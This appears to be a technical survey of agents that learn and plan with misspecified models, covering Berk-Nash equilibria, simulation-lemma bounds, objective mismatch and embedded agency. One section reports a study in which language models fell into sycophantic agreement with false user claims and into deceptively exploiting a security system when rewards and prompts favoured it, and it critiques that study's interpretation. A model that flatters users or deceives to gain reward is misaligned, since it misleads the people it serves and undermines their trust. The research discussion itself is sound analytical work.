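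Another example is based on a story by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An instructor praises or criticises students after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, so the feedback has no effect. The instructor's models leave out regression to the mean, which is the tendency for an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. If she criticises every below-average performance and praises the rest, students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average after criticism and get worse by the same amount after praise. She concludes that criticism works and starts to criticise some above-average performances too. She has plenty of data on both actions, but her rule for choosing between them creates the pattern. If she chose at random, she would find no average change after either.

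### States, memory and cycles

The seller and the instructor face the same situation every time. Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, study agents whose actions also change the state they are in. They measure a model's misfit as

$$D(\nu \mid \pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s)\, \pi(a \mid s)\, D\big(\mu(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,\nu(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)$$

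where $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that the agent spends in state $s$ in the long run if it follows $\pi$. An equilibrium is a policy and a model such that the policy is optimal for the model over the whole future, and the model fits the policy's data best. Errors in rare states count for little. An error of 5 nats in a state that the agent visits once in 10,000 steps adds 0.0005 nats to the misfit, half as much as an error of 0.001 nats at every step, even if the rare state is an emergency.

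Zhu and Han prove that such an equilibrium exists under several conditions. One is that the agent keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows. The lever that pays from its second pull breaks this condition because it never returns to the first of its two states. Zhu and Han also point out that equilibria are hard to compute, since the best policy can change abruptly when the model changes slightly. They get around this by making the agent's choices slightly random.

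*Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) uses sets of actions to describe behaviour that may never settle. A set is self-justified if every action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits the outcomes of a mixture of actions from that set. The actions in the largest such set are called Berk-Nash rationalizable. One can find them by starting with all actions and repeatedly deleting those that are not optimal under any belief that best fits the outcomes of a mixture of the remaining actions. Esponda and Pouzo prove that, with probability 1, every action the agent takes infinitely often is in this largest set, whether or not its behaviour converges. The set may also contain actions that the agent eventually abandons.

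Both of the seller's prices are rationalizable, because sales at each price support a belief that favours the other. Whether the seller visibly cycles depends on its memory. If it fits its line to all past sales, it ends up charging the high price about once in 36 periods. *Which misspecifications persist* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) studies agents in successive generations, where each generation fits its models to the previous generation's data. If one generation of sellers always charged 2, the next would charge 10, and the one after that would return to 2.

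### Sycophancy and deception as equilibria

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models, beginning with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. When a user says something false, the agent either agrees or corrects it. Agreement earns a reward of 1 with probability $p_S$ and honest correction with probability $p_H$; otherwise the reward is 0. The agent assumes that these probabilities are $\theta$ for agreement and $1-\theta$ for correction, and it learns only $\theta$. It therefore can't represent a user who often rewards both, and each reward for agreement lowers its estimate of the probability that correction is rewarded.

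If the agent agrees a share $\pi_S$ of the time, the best-fitting value is

$$\theta^* = \pi_S\, p_S + (1-\pi_S)(1-p_H)$$

and the agent prefers to agree when $\theta^*$ is above ½. For example, suppose agreement earns the reward 60% of the time and honesty 90%. An agent that always agrees arrives at $\theta^* = 0.6$, infers that honesty would succeed only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest arrives at $\theta^* = 0.1$ and stays honest. Both are equilibria, but the first agent loses 0.3 per interaction. If both actions succeed only 30% of the time, each makes the other look better, and the agent keeps switching. Honesty is the only rationalizable action when $p_H$ is above ½ and $p_S$ below it. An agent that knew both probabilities would be honest whenever $p_H$ was higher than $p_S$.

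Xu and colleagues treat hallucination as the same problem, with a fluent false answer replacing agreement and a true answer replacing correction. The theorem applies unchanged, but they did not test hallucination separately.

They use a different setting for strategic deception. Deceiving brings a reward of $V_S$ if it succeeds and $V_F$ if the agent is caught, and honesty always brings $V_H$. Deception is worthwhile only if the agent believes that the probability of being caught is below

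$$p_{\text{critical}} = \frac{V_S - V_H}{V_S - V_F}$$

The agent can consider only probabilities within a fixed interval. If the whole interval lies below the threshold, the agent deceives forever, however often it is caught. If the whole interval lies above the threshold, the agent is always honest. If the interval spans the threshold and the true risk is above it, honesty is an equilibrium and deception is not. Deception is still rationalizable, because an honest agent never observes how risky deception is.

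### The experiments

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini-2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They report more than 30,000 trials and 1.5 million interactions. The language models' weights stayed fixed, so they could learn only from the prompt, which listed the ten most recent actions and their rewards.

In the sycophancy experiment, Xu and colleagues prompted the language model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to check the history to see what earned it. The user then said something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the language model chose whether to agree or correct the user. They tried a ten-by-ten grid of values for $p_S$ and $p_H$, with ten runs of 50 steps for each pair, and measured behaviour in the last ten steps of each run.

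The results roughly matched the theory. When only honesty usually earned the reward, the median rate of sycophancy was close to zero in all six families. When only agreement usually earned it, the language models agreed almost all the time. When both usually earned it, results varied widely between runs, and some runs got stuck on agreement. When neither usually earned it, the language models switched between the two actions most often.

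In the deception experiment, a successful exploit of a security system brought a reward of 100, getting caught brought −100, and honest reporting always brought 10. Honest reporting therefore had the higher expected reward when the risk of getting caught was above a threshold of 0.45. Xu and colleagues varied the true risk from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and used three system prompts to create three kinds of agent. The "overconfident" agents exploited the system nearly 100% of the time, even when they were certain to be caught. The "pessimistic" agents almost never did, even when there was no risk. The "conflicted" agents exploited it less often as the risk rose, but many still did so sometimes when the risk was above 0.45.

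### Do the language models hold these beliefs?

Xu and colleagues conclude that their results rule out standard equilibrium models, but the standard agent in their comparison already knows both reward probabilities. The language models had to learn them from at most ten past interactions. An agent with no misspecification could behave much like the language models if it also had to learn the probabilities from so few interactions.

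Suppose an agent remembers only its last ten steps, estimates the success rates of agreement and honesty separately using Laplace's rule, and always chooses the action with the higher estimate. After ten agreements, seven of them rewarded, it estimates 0.67 for agreement and 0.5 for honesty, for which it has no data. It keeps agreeing even if honesty would succeed 90% of the time. If both actions usually fail, a single failed agreement with no earlier data lowers the estimate for agreement to 0.33, and the agent switches to honesty, which soon fails too. So the agent gets stuck on one action when both usually succeed, and switches often when both usually fail. Its model class includes the true success rates, but it doesn't explore and its memory is short.

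An even simpler rule would also fit. An agent with no model of the user could repeat an action for as long as it produces a reward more than half the time, and otherwise try the other one.

The experiments recorded only choices, so they can't show which of these descriptions is right. Xu and colleagues support the Bayesian reading with earlier theoretical work in which learning from a prompt resembles Bayesian inference. That work makes the reading possible, but it doesn't show that these language models share the false belief that honesty must fail whenever agreement succeeds.

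A history written by the experimenter could distinguish the explanations better. Suppose it contained 90 agreements, of which 54 earned a reward, and ten honest corrections, of which nine did. An agent with the single parameter $\theta$ would estimate it at 0.55 and agree. An agent with separate estimates would see success rates of 60% for agreement and 90% for correction, and would choose to correct. The experimenter could also ask the language model how likely each action is to earn a reward, and check whether more rewards for agreement lowered its forecast for correction.

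### Do priors matter more than rewards?

Xu and colleagues also claim that an agent's prior beliefs determine whether it is safe, and that it switches abruptly between safe and unsafe behaviour instead of becoming gradually safer as its rewards change. Their sycophancy experiment offers little support for this. They changed only the rewards, and sycophancy went from almost never occurring to almost always occurring. The theory does predict sharp boundaries at ½, but those boundaries are in the rewards.

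The deception experiment did vary the supposed priors, but the prompts largely dictated the outcome. The overconfident agent's prompt put the risk of being caught below 10% and included the instruction to "rarely update this belief, even after failures". The pessimistic agent's prompt put the risk above 90% and made safety the agent's highest priority. The prompts also assigned different roles, a hacker and a cautious security researcher, so they changed the agents' apparent goals along with their beliefs. The agents ignored the evidence, but this may only show that language models follow instructions.

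The conflicted agents were told to estimate the risk, between 0.1 and 0.6, from what they observed, and they responded to the true risk. They may have kept deceiving above the threshold because their memory was short. After ten honest steps, the prompt no longer contained any record of their being caught. A Bayesian agent with a full memory would eventually stop deceiving in this setting, because repeated punishment would raise its estimate above 0.45 and honest steps would add no evidence to lower it.

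Even in the theory, the critical threshold depends on the rewards. If the penalty for getting caught were −1,000 instead of −100, the threshold would fall from 0.45 to about 0.08. An overconfident agent that could believe the risk was at most 10% would then learn to be honest if the true risk was above 10%. The theorem that an overconfident agent never changes its behaviour holds only while its entire range of beliefs lies below the threshold.

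Xu and colleagues recommend designing an agent's beliefs so that it can never justify an unsafe action. They suggest, for example, a risk-assessment module that can't output a probability of failure below a fixed minimum. If the agent planned with that probability, this would prevent deception in their game. But the designers would have to know in advance which actions need the minimum, and the agent could never learn that one of those actions was safe. Like the agent that rejects lever B after one pull, it would never collect the evidence that its estimate was wrong.

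## How much does planning lose when the model is wrong?

The minimum risk estimate that Xu and colleagues suggest is a deliberate error in the agent's model. A designer who adds one would want to know how much reward the agent could lose as a result, and the same question applies to unintended errors. In the simplest case, the agent does no learning. It has one fixed model whose probabilities are slightly wrong, and it follows the policy with the highest expected reward under that model.

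### Small errors over a long horizon

The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for Markov decision processes with rewards between 0 and 1. For each state and action, take the difference between the model's probability and the true probability of every possible next state, ignore the signs, and add them up. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest such sum, and let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in the expected reward. For any policy, the value that the model predicts then differs from the true value by at most

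$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. Suppose the model has the rewards right and $\epsilon_T$ is 0.01. A summed error of that size moves only half a percentage point of probability from the right next states to the wrong ones. Even so, the bound is 49.5, about half the highest possible value.

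The bound is so large because the horizon enters it twice. Being in the wrong state can reduce later rewards by up to 100, so an error of half a percentage point in a single step can reduce them by up to $0.005 \times 0.99 \times 100$, or about 0.5. The agent can lose this much at every step, and with this discount factor all its steps together count as much as 100 undiscounted ones.

Lobel and Parr point out that this calculation counts too much. It adds another half a percentage point of misplaced probability at every step, so after 200 steps it has misplaced all the probability there is, and it keeps adding. They track the overlap instead, which is the share of probability on which the model and the truth still agree. At least 99.5% of the overlap survives each step, so at least 61% is left after 100 steps and 37% after 200. This gives a smaller bound:

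$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

In the example, the new bound is 33.1 and the old one is 49.5. The difference grows with the horizon. At a discount factor of 0.999, the new bound is 833 and the old one is 4,995. The highest possible value is 1,000, so the old bound places no limit on the loss.

No smaller bound can hold in general. Suppose a machine yields a reward of 1 at every step until it breaks, and nothing afterwards. The real machine never breaks, but the model includes a 0.5% chance of breaking at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the machine's true value is 100, but its value under the model is 66.9.

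The bound above limits the error in one policy's predicted value. A planner can lose more than this, because its model may underestimate the best policy and also overestimate the one it chooses. Lobel and Parr show that its loss is at most twice the bound, or 66.2 in the example. Suppose the machine has a gentle setting, in which it never breaks, and a hard setting, in which it breaks with a probability of 1% per step. The model assigns a probability of 0.5% to both, so it predicts the same value for each, and an agent that happens to choose the hard setting earns 50.3 on average instead of 100. The model still forecasts the hard setting well. While the machine works, its expected log loss is only 0.002 nats per step higher than that of the true probabilities.

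The lemma requires a limit on the model's error for every state and action, which the on-policy guarantees for Bayesian agents don't provide.

### Why planners choose plans that their models overrate

A planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted value, and a plan can score highly because it is good or because the model overestimates it. The search therefore favors overestimates, whereas the model's errors would often cancel out if the planner picked a plan at random.

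Suppose one plan is worth 60 and ten others are worth 50 each. The model's estimate of each plan's value has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 5. A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimate finds the best plan about two times in three. With a thousand other plans instead of ten, it does so only about one time in eight. The highest estimate among the thousand is typically around 66, although all of them are worth 50. So the estimates are right on average, but the chosen plan's estimate tends to be too high, and searching through more plans makes this worse.

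An agent with the right prior would correct for this. If it knew that nearly all plans are worth 50 and that its estimates have a standard deviation of 5, it would attribute most of the excess over 50 in an estimate of 66 to error. In general, if the environment were drawn from the agent's prior, the reward the agent expected from its chosen policy would be right on average, but a misspecified agent has no such guarantee.

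A learned model is also less accurate in some regions than in others. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the term "model exploitation" to researchers who noticed that policies trained inside learned models tended to move into regions where the model had little data. A model-free learner that overrates an action will try it and observe the real result, but a planner that works entirely inside its model can build a long plan on the same mistake before any real observation corrects it.

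### Reversed rankings

The simulation lemma limits how far a model's values can be from the true ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks instead whether the model ranks policies in the right order. Let $J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ when $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probabilities of moving between states. Two such models, $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{T}'$, are exploitable if the agent has two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ available for which

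$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi)$$

If $\mathcal{T}$ is the real environment and $\mathcal{T}'$ is the agent's model, the agent would prefer $\pi'$ although $\pi$ is better.

The main theorem is that exploitability is nearly unavoidable when the agent has many policies to choose from. It covers finite Markov decision processes and any set of policies that contains some policy together with all those that differ from it only slightly in their action probabilities. In such a set, two models are always exploitable unless one of them rates every policy equally or both produce exactly the same ranking. Outside these two cases, the models must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their rankings cannot differ only in ties, with one model rating two policies equally and the other preferring one of them.

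The proof considers small changes to a policy. A policy's value under each model rises fastest in some direction, for example towards choosing the first action more often in one state and less often in another. If the two models' directions differ at some policy, some small change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other. The policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. Otherwise, the directions agree everywhere in the set, and the harder half of the proof shows that the two models must then rank all policies identically. This half relies on the value being a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, so the value's behaviour in one small region determines its behaviour everywhere.

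The theorem still applies if the agent is restricted to the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best, however narrow, or to sets of nearly deterministic policies.

However, a reversed pair may not reduce the reward the planner gets. Suppose three levers lead to a reward with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the model swaps the last two. The model is exploitable, but the agent still pulls the first lever and loses nothing. The policies in the proof can also be so close together that choosing the wrong one loses almost no reward. The theorem shows that some reversal exists, but not that it involves the policy the planner ranks highest or that the loss is large. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a safety concern in practice.

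### Wrong models and wrong rewards

The definition copies one that Joar Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022. They kept the environment fixed and compared two reward functions, the one the designer wanted and the one the agent received. They proved a similar impossibility theorem, which is a special case of the new one.

Whenever a wrong model makes an agent rank two policies in the wrong order, there is a reward function that would produce the same reversal in the real environment. But a wrong reward function can also cause reversals that no wrong model could. Suppose the designer rewards one action and the agent's reward function rewards another. The agent then ranks always taking the second action above always taking the first, while the designer ranks them the other way. An error about what the actions lead to could not cause this reversal, because the designer's reward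 depends only on the action.

The results also differ when the agent has only finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that under mild conditions, a designer can then find a reward function that ranks the policies differently from the true one without reversing any pair. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a small correction to their statement.) There is no such guarantee for models. One reason is that a policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. Another is that a designer can scale a reward or flip its sign, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

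This contrast gives little cause for alarm. The counterexample for models has three policies: one earns 1 at every step, one earns 0 at every step, and one always earns something in between, wherever its actions lead. Every possible model ranks them in the same order. No model's ranking can therefore differ from the true one, harmlessly or harmfully, and an agent with a completely wrong model would still choose the best policy.

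### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Since exact agreement is too much to ask for, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a weaker condition. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and each sees a difference of more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be half the largest summed error, $\epsilon_T/2$. With rewards between 0 and 1, there is no reversal of that size if the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

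$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The formula comes from setting Lobel and Parr's bound equal to $\varepsilon$. For the half-percentage-point error in the earlier example, $\delta$ is 0.005. A designer who tolerates reversals of up to 1 can then plan with an effective horizon of about 15 steps, or a discount factor of about 0.934. Tolerating reversals of up to 10 allows about 50 steps, and a horizon of 100 steps requires tolerating reversals of up to 33.1. The horizon grows slowly as the model improves. With the tolerance at 1, cutting the error to a hundredth extends the horizon from about 15 steps to only about 142.

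A short horizon can make an agent give up a large later reward for a small immediate one. At a discount factor of 0.934, the agent prefers a reward of 0.001 now to a reward of 0.9 a hundred steps later. Whether a short horizon is worthwhile depends on how much the agent could have gained by looking further ahead, and on whether its model is good enough for it to find those gains. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that an agent should plan with a shorter horizon when it has little data.

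The condition also limits losses less than its name suggests. The model of the two-setting machine rated both settings equally, so it did not reverse their order, but the agent could still lose almost 50 by choosing the wrong one. A limit on $\varepsilon$-exploitation alone does not rule out such losses, because it applies only when the difference is large under both models. Within the safe horizon, the simulation lemma bounds the model's error for any policy by $\varepsilon$, so the planner loses at most $2\varepsilon$.

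### The best forecaster may be the wrong model to plan with

All these bounds tighten as the model's largest error shrinks. But an agent that learns a model usually judges it by its average accuracy, and if no model in the class is true, the one with the best average may be wrong about what the agent needs to know to plan well.

For example, suppose lever A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and lever B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7. After every pull, the agent also sees a panel of flickering lights unrelated to the reward. It has two models, both right about lever A. The first predicts the lights perfectly but gives B a 0.5 chance of reward, so its expected log loss is 0.082 nats above the minimum on each pull of B. The second has the right probability for B, but its expected log loss on the lights is 0.1 nats above the minimum on every pull. Even if the agent pulls B every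 time, the first model predicts better overall, so Bayes' rule eventually makes the agent certain of it. The agent then plans with that model, pulls A, and gets 0.1 less expected reward per pull than it would from B. An agent that had ignored the lights would have chosen B.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this general problem objective mismatch. The agent trains its model to predict the next state, then uses it to earn reward, but better predictions do not guarantee more reward. They compared 1,000 models on a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 on making a simulated two-legged "half cheetah" run. Models that better predicted an expert's trajectories tended to earn more reward, but accuracy measured across the whole range of possible states had no clear relationship with reward.

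They also took a model with which planning earned a reward of 176 on the pole task, and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that lowered the reward without lowering the model's predictive score. Planning with the altered model earned only 98, although its predictive score was slightly better. Along an expert's trajectory, the two models led to similar plans except at one moment, when a small change in the model had a large effect on the chosen action.

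This result shows that a model can predict well and still lead to bad plans, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model, because Lambert and colleagues deliberately searched for one. The comparison of thousands of normally trained models is better evidence on that question. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a later survey, reports that other researchers have often found no correlation between a model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting actions.

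One remedy is to give more weight to the parts of the environment that matter for the task. Lambert and colleagues weighted each training example by its closeness to the best trajectory. The agent then learned the pole task from less data, but the method was less reliable with large datasets. It also requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, which is usually what the agent is trying to find.

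### Models that keep only what matters for value

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take the idea further and drop the requirement that the model predict observations. A planner uses a model to calculate Bellman updates. It starts with a guess $v(s)$ at the value of each state and improves it by looking one step ahead:

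$$(\mathcal{B}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big)$$

Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and a given set of guesses if they produce the same update for every policy and guess in those sets. To be value equivalent to the real environment, a model only needs to get certain averages right. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, with equal probability. A model in which the action always leads to a state worth 5 gives the same update, although it never predicts the correct next state. In the example with the lights, a model could omit the lights.

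Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity should use it to learn such a model. They also argue that this principle explains the success of several systems, including MuZero, which plans with a learned model in board games and Atari games. A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), likewise argues that older methods may model irrelevant parts of the environment because they ignore what the model is for.

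Value equivalence weakens the realizability assumption. The class no longer has to contain the true environment, only a model that gives the right updates for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of guesses. If these sets are too small, the planner may reach policies or values for which the model is wrong. Making them large enough brings back the original requirement. For instance, suppose the guesses include, for every state, one that assigns 1 to that state and 0 to all others, and the policies include every action. The updates then determine the probability of every next state, so the model must have all the true probabilities.

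A model tailored to one task may also be useless for another. If the designer later rewards the agent for predicting the lights, the agent can't do so with a model that omits them.

### When the class is only slightly wrong

An agent that is still learning has to find a good model as well as plan with it. Even if some model in its class is nearly right everywhere, the agent can go on choosing actions that are far from optimal.

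Suppose there are a million levers, each described by 10,000 numbers. In every model in the agent's class, a lever's payoff is a weighted sum of its numbers, and the models differ only in the weights. If one of these models were exactly true and the payoffs had no noise, 10,000 well-chosen pulls would determine the weights, and therefore the payoffs of all million levers.

Suppose one lever pays 0.5 and the rest pay nothing. The levers' descriptions will probably barely overlap if each is a random sequence of the values 0.01 and −0.01. Multiplying a description by itself number by number and adding up the products gives 1. With a probability of about 99%, the same calculation gives a sum between −0.08 and 0.08 for every pair of different levers. In that case, a model whose weights are half the good lever's description predicts 0.5 for that lever and a payoff within 0.04 of zero for each of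 the others, so the class contains a model whose error is never more than 0.04.

But for each of the million levers, the class contains a similar model in which that lever is the good one. When the agent pulls a lever and gets nothing, it rules out that lever but learns nothing about which of the others is good. On average it needs about half a million pulls to find the good one. If it gives up earlier, it loses 0.5 per pull, more than twelve times the best model's largest error. Making the descriptions four times as long halves the overlap and so doubles this ratio. The agent loses this much because it has to allow for errors of 0.04, and so can't generalise from the levers it has tried.

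### A slightly wrong prior

The agent's models may also be right while its weights on them are wrong. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) studies short tasks in which the environment is drawn from a true prior $P$, but the agent uses a different prior $P'$. One example is a news website that can make only a few recommendations before a new visitor leaves. The agent would eventually learn the truth, but that helps little when it has so few steps.

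They measure the distance between the priors by total variation, the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any event. If the average payoffs of the levers differ by at most $B$, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior loses at most

$$2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P, P') \cdot B$$

over $H$ pulls, compared with Thompson sampling with the right one. As in the simulation lemma, the horizon enters twice. At each pull, the wrong prior changes the agent's choice with a probability of at most twice the distance, on average. Over the whole task, the probability that its history comes out differently is then at most $2H$ times the distance, and a different history can cost at most $B$ on each of the $H$ pulls.

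If the distance is 0.001 and $B$ is 1, the loss is at most 0.2 over ten pulls and 20 over a hundred. At 500 pulls the bound equals the total attainable reward. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the loss does grow with the square of the horizon in the worst case, by constructing priors with very many levers for which the loss is about a quarter of the bound.

The result extends to other algorithms whose choices change gradually with their beliefs, but not to every Bayesian algorithm. For example, an agent might always pull a particular lever if its prior gives that lever any chance of being the best. A tiny change in the prior can then change the agent's behaviour completely.

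The Bayes-optimal policy can also change abruptly, as it does when the ten-pull lever agent's weight on "B pays" crosses 0.13, but the average loss is small. If the right weight is 0.14, always pulling A has an expected total of 6, compared with 6.04 for trying B. In general, if rewards are between 0 and 1, changing the prior changes the average value of any fixed policy by at most $H$ times the distance between the priors. By the same doubling argument as before, the Bayes-optimal agent loses at most $2H$ times that distance, so here the bound grows only linearly with the horizon.

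How the agent plans can matter more than small errors in its prior. In one of Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, the agent had ten pulls on 20 levers, with 16 possible patterns of payoffs. Four of the levers quickly revealed the pattern but never paid well. Thompson sampling never pulled them, even with the correct prior, because it only pulls levers that might be the best. Given the correct prior, a method that looked one step ahead and accounted for the value of information did much better than any version of Thompson sampling.

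Nobody knows the right prior for the weights of a large neural network. Van der Vaart and colleagues examined the weights of networks trained on 18 simple tasks and found more extreme values than the usual bell-shaped prior allows for. Replacing it with a Laplace prior, which gives extreme values more probability, improved performance with little extra effort, and a prior learned from other tasks did better still.

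The bounds for a slightly wrong prior are averages over environments drawn from the true prior, so they don't guarantee that an agent will do well in one particular environment, such as the one in which lever B pays. They are also uninformative when the agent gives zero weight to every environment that can occur. The distance between the priors is then 1, the largest possible, even if each real environment differs from one of the agent's models by only 0.001 in the payoff of a single lever.

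## Can an agent's models include a world that contains the agent?

In most of the examples so far, a designer who noticed the problem could have added the missing model, such as one of a lever that alternates or a scale that reads too high. A true model of a world that contains the agent is much harder to add. The agent is smaller than that world, so it cannot store or simulate all of it. What happens in the world also depends on what the agent does, which depends on the agent's model of the world. Unlimited computing power would remove the problem of size but not this self-reference.

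Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to illustrate the difference between what they call dualistic and embedded agents. Alexei, the dualistic agent, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy, the embedded agent, lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is made of the same material as everything around her, her world may contain copies of her, and events in it can change how she thinks.

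### A world with a slot for the agent

AIXI is dualistic. Each of its models is a program that takes actions as input and outputs percepts, and nothing inside the program produces the actions. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a world with a slot that the agent fits into.

The slot makes it hard for AIXI to represent damage to its own hardware. Suppose an idealised processor runs AIXI and controls a robot, and AIXI has learned a program that simulates the robot's surroundings in detail. Using the simulation, AIXI can foresee that smashing the camera would turn the image black. But the simulated motors get their commands from the program's input, not from the simulated processor, so they keep working after the simulated processor is destroyed. A longer program could add a rule that commands have no effect once the processor is gone. Until the processor is destroyed, both programs predict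 the same percepts, so no observation can change their relative weights.

For example, suppose the robot has ten steps left, normally earns a reward of 1 per step, and can sell its processor for a reward of 3. If it sells now, the shorter program predicts 3 for this step and 1 for each of the nine remaining steps, a total of 12. The longer program predicts 3 and then nothing. If the extra rule takes ten bits, AIXI gives the shorter program about a thousand times as much weight. It therefore expects a total of 11.99 from selling and 10 from not selling, so it sells.

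Even the longer program represents the damage as a change in the outside world that stops commands from working. AIXI's planning formula takes a maximum at every future step, so the agent always expects to choose the best action. The agent has no direct way to model a fault that would make it choose differently.

### Too small to hold the world

An embedded agent cannot keep a complete model of its world, because the model would have to include the agent and so include itself. The agent's memory also has too few states to represent each state of the world separately, since a memory of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible states and a world that contains this memory and one more bit has twice as many.

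A complete description of the world might still be short. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a small agent could in principle know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions. It would have a true model of everything, but it couldn't work out most of what the model predicts. For example, it would have to simulate itself faster than it runs to forecast its own action at step 1,000 that way.

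Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI explains rational behaviour only for an agent much larger than its environment, and that an agent smaller than its environment may need to solve different kinds of problems. They accept that a theory may describe agents nobody could build, so their objection is not merely that AIXI is too slow to run.

### Players who have to predict each other

Self-reference becomes a problem as soon as the world contains a second agent as powerful as the first. AIXI's models are all computable, but AIXI itself is not, so its model class doesn't include a world that contains another AIXI.

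*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the other agent to the class of models doesn't solve the problem. If player 1 adds player 2's policy to its models, its beliefs change, and its own best policy may change too. Player 2 then needs a new model of player 1, which may change player 2's policy in turn. The players need a class that already contains the best policies for players who use that class. Finding a large class of this kind is called the grain of truth problem.

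Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 why it would be useful for an agent's models to include a world that contains the agent. They studied games that repeat forever, in which the players observe each other's moves and know their own payoffs. If every player is Bayes-optimal and gives positive weight to the others' actual strategies, the players learn to predict how the game will go. Their behaviour eventually comes close to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to another strategy.

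*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies that includes the Bayes-optimal strategy for a player who believes the other player's strategy is in the class. In each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. A player who is confident that the other will first defect in round 20 does best to defect from round 19, which is another strategy in the class. If the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, it no longer contains the Bayes-optimal strategy.

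Larger classes seemed to be impossible. John Nachbar proved in 1997 that in many repeated games, no class of strategies can meet four plausible conditions at once:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class stays the same under simple changes, such as renaming the actions.
- For every randomised strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomised strategy gives at least some fixed probability.
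- Every player has a nearly best response within the class.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle in 2001. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match; otherwise the second wins. Suppose we add a small random amount to each payoff. A rational player randomises only if both choices have exactly the same expected payoff, which has probability 0, so neither player randomises. If they learned to predict each other, the one who was about to lose would switch, and the prediction would be wrong. The players must therefore either fail to learn to predict each other or fail to act rationally.

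### Reflective oracles

Two programs that try to predict each other by running each other never finish, because the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed avoiding this by giving all programs access to a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle.

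A question to the oracle consists of a program $T$ that can toss coins, an input $x$ and a number $p$. It asks whether $T$, given $x$, prints 1 with a probability greater than $p$. In the version that Leike and colleagues use, where programs print 0 or 1, the oracle must follow three rules:

1. If $T$ prints 1 with a probability greater than $p$, the oracle answers yes.
2. If $T$ prints 0 with a probability greater than $1-p$, the oracle answers no.
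3. In every other case, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random.

The third rule applies when the probability of a 1 is exactly $p$. It can also apply when $T$ might run forever without printing anything. In that case, the oracle's answers in effect divide the probability that $T$ prints nothing between the outputs 0 and 1.

Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will print 1 with a probability greater than ½, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Random answers prevent this from creating a contradiction like the one in the sentence "this sentence is false".

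| How often the oracle answers yes | How often the program prints 1 | Answer the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | No |
| Never | Always | Yes |
| 60% of the time | 40% of the time | No |
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | Either |

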